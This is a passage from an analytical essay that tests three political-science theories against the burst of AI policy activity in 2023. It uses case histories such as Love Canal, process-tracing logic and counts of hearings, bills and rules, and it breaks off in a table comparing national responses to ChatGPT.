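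Another problem is that people study AI policy in 2023 because so much happened. We can't learn from a case chosen this way how often policies change suddenly, just as we can't learn from the year's largest earthquake how common large earthquakes are. A bell curve also allows some large changes. Perhaps ChatGPT was a very strong signal, and governments responded in proportion.

The budget studies make it unsurprising that some area of policy changed sharply in 2023, but they do not explain why it was AI. A single case can be used to test the mechanism, by checking whether the policy image changed, whether new venues became involved, and whether the most difficult decisions lagged behind the easiest ones.

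### A theory without dates

Baumgartner and colleagues concede that they "cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations", which is a fair criticism of a theory of sudden change. They compare policy to a pile of sand on which somebody drops one grain at a time. Most grains do nothing and a few cause landslides, but those few are no different from the others.

Punctuated equilibrium theory can't predict when sudden change will come. That is a reasonable limit for a theory of systems, just as plate tectonics is still informative though geologists can't predict when earthquakes will happen. But it makes the theory less useful for explaining a single year. The theory offers a reason why pressure could build up unnoticed before 2023, but it doesn't explain why the jump came that year. It also doesn't explain why Biden's order required reporting rather than licensing, a question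 on which Kingdon's theory is more useful.

It is also unclear how long a punctuation lasts. Cairney warns against equating one with a single event, since the process can continue for years before policy settles. American tobacco policy took from the 1950s to the 2000s to reverse completely. A defender of the theory can therefore call 2023 a punctuation if its measures last, or the first stage of one if they don't.

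Baumgartner and colleagues admit that the theory became vaguer as it became more general, and they call the later version "less a theory and more a framework". They consider this a minor drawback given the research it inspired. It is a bigger drawback for explaining 2023, because the general version fits almost any delay followed by a burst of action.

### Did AI have a policy monopoly to break?

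In the nuclear case, opponents attacked and eventually destroyed an established arrangement. Frontier AI was too new to have such a settled arrangement, so it is doubtful that the earlier version of the theory applies to it.

AI had a favourable image in Washington. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 was mainly about research and American leadership, and companies faced few restrictions on what they trained or released. But a less favourable image existed even before ChatGPT. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, dealt with discrimination and privacy.

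The institutional half of a monopoly is much harder to find. AI had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission, and no congressional committee had exclusive control of it. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee could therefore question Sam Altman without having to take the subject away from any other body.

The companies did not hold a policy monopoly merely because they made the important decisions and governments let them. A company may be free to act because officials protect it or because they have not thought about it, and only protection counts as a policy monopoly. Protection usually leaves evidence, such as committees refusing to hold hearings or agencies turning away critics. Without such evidence, inattention is the simpler explanation for the policy stability before 2023.

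Two parts of the theory survive this objection. The later version requires only limited attention and friction, which exist for new subjects as well as old ones. New subjects do complicate the statistics, because percentage growth from zero is undefined. The theory also covers how monopolies begin. Baumgartner and Jones wrote in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* that governments often create new institutions when an issue emerges, and that these can remain for decades. The 1940s, when Congress set up the nuclear institutions, may therefore be a better comparison for 2023 than the 1970s, when those institutions collapsed.

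That comparison is also imperfect, because the nuclear monopoly grew out of enthusiasm, whereas politicians in 2023 were both alarmed by AI and eager for its benefits. Still, a small circle of officials, AI companies and specialists could over time come to control policy on frontier models, much as an earlier circle controlled nuclear power. Few outsiders can follow technical subjects such as compute thresholds and model testing, and an issue's technical image helps keep outsiders away.

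### What the theory predicts for 2023

If Baumgartner and Jones are right, government activity on AI should have stayed fairly flat in the years before 2023 while the technology improved, and then risen abruptly. Press coverage, public concern and official attention should have risen at about the same time. Crime followed a similar pattern in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings peaked together. Federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

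If punctuated equilibrium explains what happened in 2023, the image of AI should have changed along with the institutions handling it. Politicians who had talked mostly about innovation should have begun to talk about danger, and bodies that had shown little interest in AI should have claimed a role because the new image touched on their own work. A shift of initiative from Congress to the White House would fit the theory, provided that officials also came to understand AI differently.

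Friction should have made easy actions much more common than hard ones. Hearings and declarations are easy, an executive order is harder, and a law is hardest, so 2023 should have produced many hearings and declarations but few or no laws. This prediction is weak on its own, since almost any theory of politics implies it. A more distinctive prediction is that officials should have been working through a backlog, acting on years-old complaints about bias, privacy and jobs as well as on the risks that had just reached the headlines.

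Finally, new institutions should outlast the surge of attention, because an office with staff and a budget gives some people a reason to keep working on the subject and defending their role in it.

The theory would be weaker if the same committees and agencies had handled AI throughout, with the same understanding of it, and had simply become busier. It would also be weaker if the burst of attention had left no lasting change in who makes the decisions. The most damaging finding would be that hearings, bills and rules on AI had been growing steadily for years before ChatGPT, and that 2023 roughly continued that trend.

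## How repeated alarm can drive policy: availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein wanted to know why the American government spent billions of dollars on some small dangers and did little about much larger ones. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up abandoned waste dumps. Poor diet and lack of exercise, which killed about 300,000 Americans a year, received almost no attention while concern about dumps soared. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, blamed availability cascades, self-reinforcing processes in which talk about a risk makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more talk. They built the theory from existing psychology experiments and a few American scares, so it rests on much less systematic evidence than Baumgartner and Jones's theory, which draws on decades of budget data.

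### Judging a risk by what comes to mind

The theory starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. This often works, but news coverage can make a rare event easy to remember. For instance, people overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution and underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma.

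In a cascade, some people's alarm frightens others, whose alarm then frightens more. The availability heuristic does not produce this by itself. If a million people see news of a plane crash and each decides that flying is dangerous, they are reacting to the crash rather than to one another.

Cascades form most easily on questions that people cannot check for themselves. In 2023, it was much harder for people to check whether humans could lose control of AI than whether chatbots invented facts.

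### How two signals can alarm a whole town

In the informational part of a cascade, people infer a risk from others' concern. This is reasonable, since few people can test their own drinking water. But they usually hear other people's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

Suppose the residents of a town say in turn whether they think a waste dump is dangerous. At the start, the odds that it is dangerous are even. Each resident has a private signal, such as illness in the family or the lack of it, that is right 60 percent of the time. An alarming signal is 1.5 times as likely if the dump is dangerous as if it is safe (60 percent against 40), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, while a reassuring signal divides them by 1.5. Each resident says whichever seems more likely, or follows their own signal if the odds are even.

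| Resident | Own signal | Odds of danger before own signal | Odds after own signal | Says the dump is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarming | 1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | Dangerous |
| 2 | Alarming | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | Dangerous |
| 3 | Reassuring | 2.25 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | Dangerous |
| 4 | Reassuring | 2.25 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | Dangerous |

The third resident has a reassuring signal but still faces odds of 1.5 to 1 for danger, and so follows the first two. The fourth knows that the third would have said "dangerous" whatever their signal was, and so learns nothing from that answer. The fourth therefore faces the same odds and follows too. So does everyone afterwards, which means a thousand people may end up calling the dump dangerous based on two signals.

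If the dump is safe, the first two residents will both get alarming signals 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If they disagree, the odds return to even and the process starts again with the third. Including these restarts, the town ends up wrongly alarmed about 31 percent of the time. If the dump is dangerous, the town is wrongly reassured equally often. The town is therefore right about 69 percent of the time, not much better than the 60 percent for one resident alone. A thousand residents who shared their actual signals would almost never be wrong.

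Such a consensus is also fragile. Suppose a laboratory announces that the dump is safe, based on a test that everyone knows is right 80 percent of the time. The announcement divides the odds of danger by 4, from 2.25 to 1 to about 0.56 to 1. Even a resident with an alarming signal would then put the odds at only 0.84 to 1, so every later resident would call the dump safe.

Real people reason less carefully than these residents. Someone who mistook the first three statements for three independent signals would put the odds of danger at about 3.4 to 1. Real people also differ in how much they know and whom they trust, so a cascade may not spread beyond one group. In 2023, a cascade could have spread among a few hundred officials, researchers and journalists without involving most voters.

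### Keeping doubts private

In the reputational part of a cascade, people voice or hide views to keep others' approval. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still call it worrying, in case the public later decides it was serious. Kuran and Sunstein call this "reputational insurance".

The informational and reputational parts strengthen each other. Listeners who take the official's concern as sincere have another reason to worry. As more people worry, expressing doubt becomes riskier for a person's reputation. The remaining sceptics hear fewer people who agree with them and may begin to doubt their own judgment.

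Kuran and Sunstein think this happened after TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. In their account, officials did not believe terrorists were responsible but feared that saying so would seem callous. Forty-five days after its creation, a White House commission proposed extensive measures against terrorism, which were estimated to cost taxpayers $400 million a year. However, Kuran and Sunstein offer only unspecified "indications" of what the officials privately believed.

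Fear of disapproval can also suppress alarm. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of people who worry about global warming but keep quiet because others would treat them as fanatics. Similarly, AI researchers who feared human extinction may have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, until Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others signed a public statement about the risk. Some of the apparent rise in alarm in 2023 may therefore have been old worries that people now felt able to express.

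### From Love Canal to Congress

Advocates often bring a cascade to Congress by giving information to sympathetic members, who hold hearings at which the advocates testify. Reporters cover the hearings, worried constituents call their representatives, and the subject gets more attention. News outlets have little time to check a frightening story because their rivals may publish it first. Legislators who want to keep their seats find the pressure hard to resist, and a committee that deals with one danger has little reason to compare it with others. Baumgartner and Jones counted hearings mainly as a measure of official attention, but in this account hearings also help create it.

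Kuran and Sunstein's most detailed case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school was built on the site, and more than 200 houses were built around it. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain and snow, and local newspapers began reporting residents' fears.

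In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that basements near the dump contained low levels of carcinogens but did not consider them threatening. That June a resident, Lois Gibbs, read the newspaper stories and started going door to door. Health officials gave residents test results without explaining them, so neighbours compared illnesses and drew their own conclusions.

In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area temporarily. This precaution alarmed the other residents, and Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to them. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency.

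Within days, scientists began to say that people were overstating the danger, and Carey moderated his language, but the fear continued. In 1980 a study for the Justice Department reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and somebody leaked it to the press before EPA had finished reviewing it. In May a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more families. An expert panel that Carey had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this made little difference. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous sites.

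In the town example, one credible test was enough to reverse the consensus, but Carey's panel barely affected the consensus about Love Canal. Kuran and Sunstein point to reputation, since anyone who questioned the danger risked looking like an accomplice in a cover-up. Distrust would explain it equally well, because residents who thought the state was protecting itself had no reason to believe its experts. Scott (2008) reports in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* that Gibbs was still calling the health department's research a "final whitewash" thirty years later.

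### Was the danger exaggerated?

Kuran and Sunstein wrote that follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends at Love Canal, and later research partly supports them. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) could not show a difference in overall death rates between former residents and other New Yorkers. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) identified 304 cancers among 5,052 people, about 5 percent fewer than expected. Bladder and kidney cancers were 44 and 48 percent more common than expected, but the numbers were small enough for chance to explain this. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues also criticised an early study that reported chromosome damage, because it tested a few volunteers and had no control group.

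The evidence on births is more worrying. In *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, Austin and colleagues (2011) found a significantly higher risk of premature birth among children born at Love Canal before the evacuation. They also describe two studies from the mid-1980s in which homeowners on wet ground, where chemicals might have travelled, had more underweight babies than those on dry ground. The measure of exposure was crude, but "no abnormal health trends" was too confident a summary even in 1999.

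The dispute may never be fully settled. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, pointed out that researchers could not measure people's exposure before 1978, and that the former residents were still fairly young when the follow-up ended in 1996. The evacuation also makes the later health records harder to interpret, because if families stayed healthy afterward, moving away may be the reason.

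People also disagree about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the claim, apple sales collapsed, and the manufacturer withdrew the product. EPA's later estimate was one in 250,000, about sixty times lower. NRDC's *All About Alar* defends the campaign and says the government's attempts to debunk it contained factual errors.

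But EPA had proposed in September 1985 to ban all food uses of Alar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It’s About Apples, and Growers’ Attempt to Make Them Redder*. The Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* reported that in May 1989 the agency found no emergency but said lifetime exposure might be an unreasonable risk. The campaigners had probably exaggerated a risk that regulators already wanted to remove.

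A cascade can form around a real risk. The term describes how a belief spreads, whether or not the belief is true. Kuran and Sunstein accept this and think some cascades do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They chose cases where they thought the alarm was excessive, so we cannot use those cases to estimate how often cascades mislead people.

Official reassurance is not always reliable either. In Toone, Tennessee, residents near a pesticide dump complained that their well water caused rashes. County and state health departments tested the wells and said they were clean. EPA then found high levels of dangerous chemicals. The health departments had tested only for germs, according to a former EPA official in EPA's *Tom Jorling* (2005).

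### Gibbs, Jorling and two kinds of entrepreneur

Gibbs was an availability entrepreneur, someone who tries to start or steer a cascade. She and her neighbours once decided to take two coffins, an adult's and a child's, to the state capitol to stay in the news. Such people may be entirely sincere, and Kuran and Sunstein think most of them more or less believe their own warnings.

An availability entrepreneur tries to change what people talk about, while a policy entrepreneur attaches a prepared proposal to a problem. Gibbs, an availability entrepreneur, could succeed without drafting a law. In meetings with officials, the policy entrepreneur Paul Ellwood persuaded the Nixon administration to back health maintenance organisations, and he did not need to frighten the public.

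Thomas Jorling, the former official who described the wells in Toone, did both jobs. Around 1970 he worked for the Senate committee behind a law that made owners and operators liable for oil spills, and Congress extended this approach to chemical spills in 1972. By 1977 he was a senior official at EPA, where dumps were becoming a serious concern. He already had a model for making polluters pay, which Superfund later used.

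Jorling also set out to get dumps into the news. He told EPA that he and his colleagues looked for sites that would attract criticism of their own agency, because Congress would not act without it. They chose the "Valley of the Drums" in Kentucky, where waste was oozing from half-buried barrels, and took congressional staff there by military helicopter with the press invited. One staff member, Curtis Moore, accused them of contriving the issue, but later became an active supporter of government intervention. Congress called Jorling to testify, as he had hoped. He explained that EPA lacked the authority and money to deal with such sites and promised a proposal, on which a task force in his office was working. (Jorling was speaking more than 25 years later and may have overstated how deliberate it all was.)

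Superfund therefore supports parts of both Kingdon's account and the cascade theory. Alarm helps to explain why Congress acted in 1980, and the earlier spill laws help to explain what it passed. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that EPA was drafting a law before the publicity of 1978, but they consider the publicity crucial to its passage. The law also covered much more than the waste dumps shown on television. In another interview, published by EPA (2015), a participant in the Senate discussions recalled that it applied to hazardous substances in general, although everyone talked about waste.

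The same distinction applies to the campaigners of 2023. The Center for AI Safety used its statement on extinction only to influence what people talked about. The Future of Life Institute used its pause letter both to spread alarm and to promote a proposal.

### What a cascade would have looked like in 2023

If a cascade determined what governments did in 2023, we would expect many of their measures to have been improvised, because officials facing a sudden demand for action have little time to develop a policy. Carter's second evacuation order, for example, came a day after the hostage-taking. If specialists had been refining a reporting duty for years, that would be evidence against a cascade as its source, though a cascade could still explain why officials finally adopted it. Researchers can trace a measure's history fairly well because drafts, papers and testimony are usually dated.

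If a cascade drove policy, the measures should also have focused on the most vivid and most repeated harms more than on equally serious ones that got less coverage. President Biden's reported reaction to deepfakes and a film is relevant only if it changed what went into his order. Researchers can compare the subjects in the news with those in the measures, and check whether public searches about AI rose before or after press coverage. A match between news and policy would still be ambiguous, since reporters and officials may both focus on a harm because it is serious.

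Officials should have had more doubts in private than they expressed in public, but this is the hardest prediction to check. Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls, but these are of little use for a few dozen senior officials who may not trust a promise of anonymity. Emails and notes from the time would be better evidence than memoirs, because an official who later claims to have been sceptical all along may just be adapting to a new mood. Without such records, the lack of public dissent is not evidence of hidden doubt, since the officials may have meant what they said.

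Finally, if a cascade drove policy, officials should have retreated once it was safe to disagree. Such a retreat is hard to interpret, partly because Kuran and Sunstein also argue that a policy can outlast the evidence for it when dissent remains unpopular. Americans still ranked waste sites among the worst environmental problems years after Love Canal. The strongest evidence would be officials who sounded alarmed in 2023 and softened their views after others did, without learning anything new about the risk. Donald Trump's cancellation of Biden's order is weak evidence because Trump had never supported it.

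## Choosing tests that separate the accounts, and a first test on counts of attention and action

All three theories predict a burst of government activity once ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI, so the burst cannot help us choose between them. We need observations that are likely under one theory and unlikely under another.

### Observations on which the theories differ

| Observation | Multiple streams | Punctuated equilibrium | Availability cascade |
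|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the proposals adopted | Specialists had worked on them for years | No firm prediction, though many should answer old complaints | Officials improvised many of them in 2023 |
| Who carried them into government | Policy entrepreneurs who had invested in them beforehand | Groups and officials who gained a role when new venues took up AI | Campaigners who spread alarm, and officials afraid of looking complacent |
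| Whether content follows vivid harms | Partly; it mostly follows what was ready | Partly; it also covers a backlog | Closely, with less on harms that got little coverage |
| Venue and image | Neither has to change | Both change and reinforce each other | The image becomes more frightening; the venue need not change |
| Official activity before 2023 | May rise and fall while specialists work on proposals | Fairly flat, then a jump | Low, then a rise that feeds on itself |
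| What remains once attention falls | Measures already adopted, while unfinished ones stall | New institutions and the groups attached to them | Less, as officials retreat when dissent becomes safe |

The age of the proposals best separates Kingdon's account from Kuran and Sunstein's. Changes of venue and image are a better test of punctuated equilibrium. Whether policies last after the scare is a weaker test, because policies produced by a cascade can also last.

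A researcher should fill in the table separately for each government action. The idea for the reporting duty in Biden's order may have been years old even if Rishi Sunak's government improvised its summit, and averaging the two would hide that difference.

### Tests a theory must pass, and tests that strongly confirm it

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single case. The researcher works out what evidence each proposed cause would have left at each step, then looks for it. For an executive order, the researcher could work back from the final text through drafts, meeting records and earlier papers to find where each provision came from.

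Kingdon's account would be seriously weakened if the measures of 2023 had no forerunners before ChatGPT. Political scientists call this a hoop test, meaning one that a theory must pass to remain plausible. Passing it gives the account little support here, since almost any measure has a forerunner somewhere.

Other evidence can be used in a smoking-gun test, where finding it strongly supports an account but not finding it does the account little harm. Suppose a White House drafter emailed a think tank to ask for its text on reporting duties, and the same wording then appeared in Biden's order. That would be very hard to explain unless the think tank had supplied the proposal, as Kingdon's account would suggest. Not finding such an email would barely weaken his account, because most such emails never become public. The equivalent for a cascade would be a private memo in which an official called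 the risk of extinction exaggerated but recommended acting because of the press.

In a hoop test, the chance of finding some piece of evidence might be 95 percent if a theory is true and 60 percent if its rival is true. Finding the evidence then multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60), but failing to find it divides them by 8 (0.40/0.05). In a smoking-gun test, the chances might be 20 percent and 2 percent. Finding the evidence then multiplies the odds by 10, while failing to find it lowers them by less than a fifth (0.80/0.98).

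### A worked example with invented numbers

The same arithmetic can combine several observations. The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose we start with even odds between multiple streams and a cascade, and then make two observations about the measures of 2023. The first is that the proposals were old. We might give this a probability of 0.9 under multiple streams and 0.4 under a cascade. The second is that the provisions followed the most vivid harms, with a probability of 0.3 under multiple streams and 0.6 under a cascade. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the starting odds by the ratio for each observation:

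1 × (0.9 / 0.4) × (0.3 / 0.6) = 1 × 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.125

The two informative observations have almost cancelled out, so the odds are now 1.125 to 1 in favour of multiple streams, a probability of about 53 percent.

The result also depends heavily on the guesses. Officials in a panic may well adopt whatever proposal is already available, and old proposals would then be quite likely under a cascade too. If we raise that probability from 0.4 to 0.7, the odds become about 0.64 to 1, which favors the cascade. The arithmetic can't settle which value is right, but the value is worth arguing about because it changes which account is favored.

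Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two observations are independent under each theory, which they may not be. For example, advocates with an old proposal on labelling AI-generated content had good reason to present it in 2023 as an answer to deepfakes. If the observations are dependent, the researcher should ask how likely old proposals were to follow vivid harms under each theory, instead of treating the second observation as independent evidence.

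### When a cascade opens the window

A more basic weakness of the sum is its assumption that exactly one of the theories is true, even though a cascade could have opened the policy window for prepared proposals.

We can add this combined account as a third possibility. Under it, old proposals are as likely as under multiple streams (0.9), and a focus on vivid harms is as likely as under a cascade (0.6). If all three accounts start with equal probability, the combined account ends at 51 percent, multiple streams alone at 26 percent and a cascade alone at 23 percent.

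The combined account wins too easily, because it uses the better number from each of the others. It also makes more claims than either, so it should arguably start with a lower probability. If it starts at 20 percent and the others at 40 percent each, it and multiple streams both end at about 35 percent, and the cascade at 31.

It is better to ask separately whether a cascade explains the attention and whether prepared proposals explain the content. The combined account should also make predictions of its own. It would predict that alarm rose before officials asked for options, that governments produced little more than statements where alarm was high but nobody had a proposal ready, and that ready proposals made no progress where nobody could connect them to the alarm.

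### Hearings, bills and rules before and after ChatGPT

Counts of government activity can test each theory's claims about timing. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute at Stanford University, publishes such counts every year. The figures on witnesses below come from its *AI Index Report 2026*, and the rest come from its *AI Index Report 2024*.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 as a multiple of 2022 |
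|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | 7.3 |
| AI bills proposed in US states | 61 | 150 | 2.5 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 | 181 | 2.1 |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 | 1.7 |
| US federal rules that mention AI | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| Laws passed that mention AI, 128 countries | 39 | 28 | 0.7 |

The activity that took the least effort grew the most, and only one of the 181 bills in Congress passed in 2023. This is consistent with friction but is weak evidence for it.

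A harder test for punctuated equilibrium is whether 2023 broke with the earlier trend, and congressional attention clearly did. The number of witnesses grew from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, or about 29 percent a year. At that pace there would have been about 23 in 2023, but there were 131.

Federal rules that mentioned AI did not jump in number until 2024. Agencies issued 3 in 2018, then 10, 16, 12 and 16 in the following years. A straight line through those five years gives about 20 for 2023, so the actual 25 was above the trend but not a break from it. The number then rose to 59 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). This delay fits friction well, though Biden's order may also have caused much of the rise, since it gave agencies a long list of work in the last weeks of 2023.

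Outside the United States, the evidence that governments had been idle is even weaker. Stanford HAI counted 24 countries that released national AI strategies in 2019 and eight in 2023. The number of binding European Union rules that mention AI peaked at 46 in 2021 and was 32 in 2023. Many of these strategies and rules promoted AI, and few dealt with frontier models. But anyone who says that governments ignored AI until ChatGPT has to explain why so many of these documents came earlier.

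The counts also offer weak evidence about image and venue. In 2020 American agencies issued four rules that expanded the use of AI and one that restricted it. In 2023 they issued three that expanded it and ten that restricted it. The number of agencies involved rose from 17 to 21. Both changes are in the direction Baumgartner and Jones would expect, but the numbers are small, and four more agencies do not amount to a new venue taking over.

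The mix of witnesses is some evidence of who benefited from the attention. According to Stanford HAI, companies supplied 28 percent of witnesses in the Congress of 2021 and 2022 and 27 percent in the next one. The share from universities rose from 19 to 25 percent, and the share from a group that includes charities and campaigners rose from 28 to 33 percent, while the government share fell. If technology companies had dominated the hearings as soon as AI became important, their share should have risen at once, but it rose only later, reaching 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025. However, testifying is only the visible part of lobbying, and a single chief executive can have more influence than a dozen professors.

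### What the counts leave out

Most of these figures come from searching documents for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a budget law that mentions AI once counts as much as a law entirely about AI. Stanford HAI classed only four of the 25 federal rules of 2023, and two of the 28 laws, as highly relevant to AI. A count of witnesses can also rise without more hearings if committees invite larger panels.

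The totals depend heavily on definitions. Stanford HAI's figures add up to 269 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 2023 alone. The researcher Heonuk Ha used narrower criteria and found 204 in the four years from 2021 to 2024, as Ha explained on the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025). Carvão and colleagues analysed 150 from 2023 and 2024. All three sources describe substantial legislative activity, but the exact number is too uncertain to support an argument. Stanford HAI also counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 2023 in one edition and 1,557 in the next, which covered five fewer countries. Comparing figures from different editions could therefore show a rise or fall that never happened.

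The state figures help show how far alarm spread. On the same Niskanen Center podcast, Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado described a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. Parinandi thinks consumer groups promoted bills to protect people from unfair algorithms, while large technology companies promoted bills to attract investment. States were more likely to adopt AI policy when Democrats had full control, and less likely when unemployment or inflation rose. Asked in 2025 about talk of extinction and mass unemployment, Parinandi said legislators were still treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem". If so, the alarm of 2023 reached Washington and London but did not take over state politics.

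### Did the public lead politicians?

Cascades depend on people reacting to each other, so the order in which groups started paying attention matters. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined this order for 2017 to 2019. It compared, week by week, about 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles.

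Members of Congress posted about AI 6.7 times in an average week. When public posts rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, members made about 1.5 more posts that week, an increase of 22 percent. If there were no link, one this strong would appear by chance about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). The effect of members' posts on public posts was only 2 percent. More newspaper coverage was also associated with 13 percent more attention in Congress. In a second model, which covered all three groups at once and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, the public accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention.

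This suggests that public interest could put AI in front of politicians well before ChatGPT. But the cascade theory is about fear, so the kind of interest matters. Schiff found a clear link when the public discussed innovation and the economy (20 percent, p = 0.015). The estimate was 13 percent for ethics and social harms (p = 0.149) and close to zero for competition with China. The ethics result is uncertain and doesn't prove there was no effect.

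The share of Congress's posts about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost zero at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019. Among the public, it rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Congress had therefore begun to see AI as a source of harm several years before ChatGPT, apparently without much prompting from the public. That fits Kingdon's idea of slow softening up by specialists better than it fits a cascade. It also counts against dating the change in AI's policy image to 2023.

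People who use the hashtag #AI are a small and enthusiastic part of the public, and a news event could have drawn both their attention and that of Congress to AI in the same week. The study also stops three years before ChatGPT and has no separate category for extinction or loss of control. We can learn from it how attention to AI normally worked, but attention may have worked differently in 2023.

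Data through 2025 point to a sharp break but are no clearer about its cause. A hand-coded list of regulatory events shows 0.15 a month before ChatGPT and 1.00 a month afterwards. An analysis compared the list with Google searches and with news articles in GDELT, a global media database. Search interest predicted more positive news coverage (p = 0.006), but not the reverse (p = 0.905). The volume of coverage did not help predict regulation once the analysis accounted for searches. The tests could not establish whether public attention led to regulation or whether attention, news and rules rose together.

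Surprisingly, the years when regulation sped up also had the most positive sustained coverage, although a scare should have made coverage more negative. However, an average over all AI news includes thousands of cheerful articles about new products, which could easily outweigh the few frightening ones that officials read. The list of events is also short. If it covers 2015 to 2025 evenly, the rates imply about 14 events in the first eight years and 37 in the last three, so one person's decisions about what counts as an event could shift the result, especially since everyone coding such a list already knows that ChatGPT was important. Public searches might also miss a cascade confined to officials and journalists.

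### Did fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

In the summer of 2023 many critics argued that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from bias, surveillance and lost jobs. Their claim, if true, would support the cascade theory, in which attention to the most vivid danger displaces attention to less vivid ones. Some evidence exists, though few people on either side offered any.

An analysis of Google searches from January 2022 onwards estimated how interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) affected interest in other AI topics, after controlling for the general rise in interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most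 other topics and people, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Critics who worked on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the scare as before it.

Funding followed a similar pattern. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making grants to groups concerned with present harms in 2023. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. Biden's order addressed bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the largest models. The summit is the best evidence for the critics, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Its organisers said that existing international bodies and national laws were better suited to dealing with other risks.

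None of this is conclusive. The search analysis assumes that no hidden factor moved both kinds of searches, which is hard to believe in a year with so many product launches. The person who ran it worked in AI governance and was closer to those worried about existential risk, and so had some stake in the answer. Grants also take months to approve, so those made in 2023 may reflect decisions from before the scare. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that any crowding out was not large. This is evidence against a cascade in which fear of extinction displaced all other worries, but it is compatible with a smaller one that added extinction to existing worries.

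Swedish newspapers show the same thing. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) sorted 74 opinion articles about AI by whether their main argument concerned near-term risk, long-term risk or neither. The number of articles rose after ChatGPT, and those on near-term risk rose the most. Only 11 of the 74 were about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of those. Academics wrote 31 of the articles. Politicians wrote 14, of which nine had no argument about risk and none concerned long-term risk. The debate was therefore growing without turning mainly to extinction, at least in a country that had no summit to host. The sample is small and comes from one country, so it isn't evidence of what Sunak's advisers were reading.

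### Milestones that brought little regulation

Several striking advances in AI came before ChatGPT. In 2012 AlexNet greatly improved how well computers could recognise images, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go. Neither appears to have led directly to any regulation. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because of worries about misuse, but that was the company's own decision. By the end of 2025, no government had adopted binding rules aimed specifically at AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins.

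These cases give more reason to doubt that new capability alone moves governments, but they do not show what made the difference in 2022, because more than one thing had changed. Anyone could use ChatGPT, whereas almost nobody could play against AlphaGo. Specialists also had several more years to prepare proposals. Kuran and Sunstein would emphasise public experience, and Kingdon would emphasise both changes. AlphaGo would be a good test of Kingdon's account only if similar proposals had been ready in 2016, which would have to be checked against the history of those proposals.

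The definition of a response can also be too narrow. Canada, China and Finland published the first national AI strategies in 2017, the year after AlphaGo's victory, and two dozen more countries followed in 2019. If AlphaGo helped bring these strategies about, it changed policy, though not regulation.

### One chatbot and four sets of legal tools

Governments around the world faced the same product from the same day, but they took very different amounts of time to act.

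| Government | Action | Days after ChatGPT's release | What it already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data protection authority blocked ChatGPT | About 120 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| China | Rules on generative AI took effect | 258 | Recent rules on algorithms and synthetic media |
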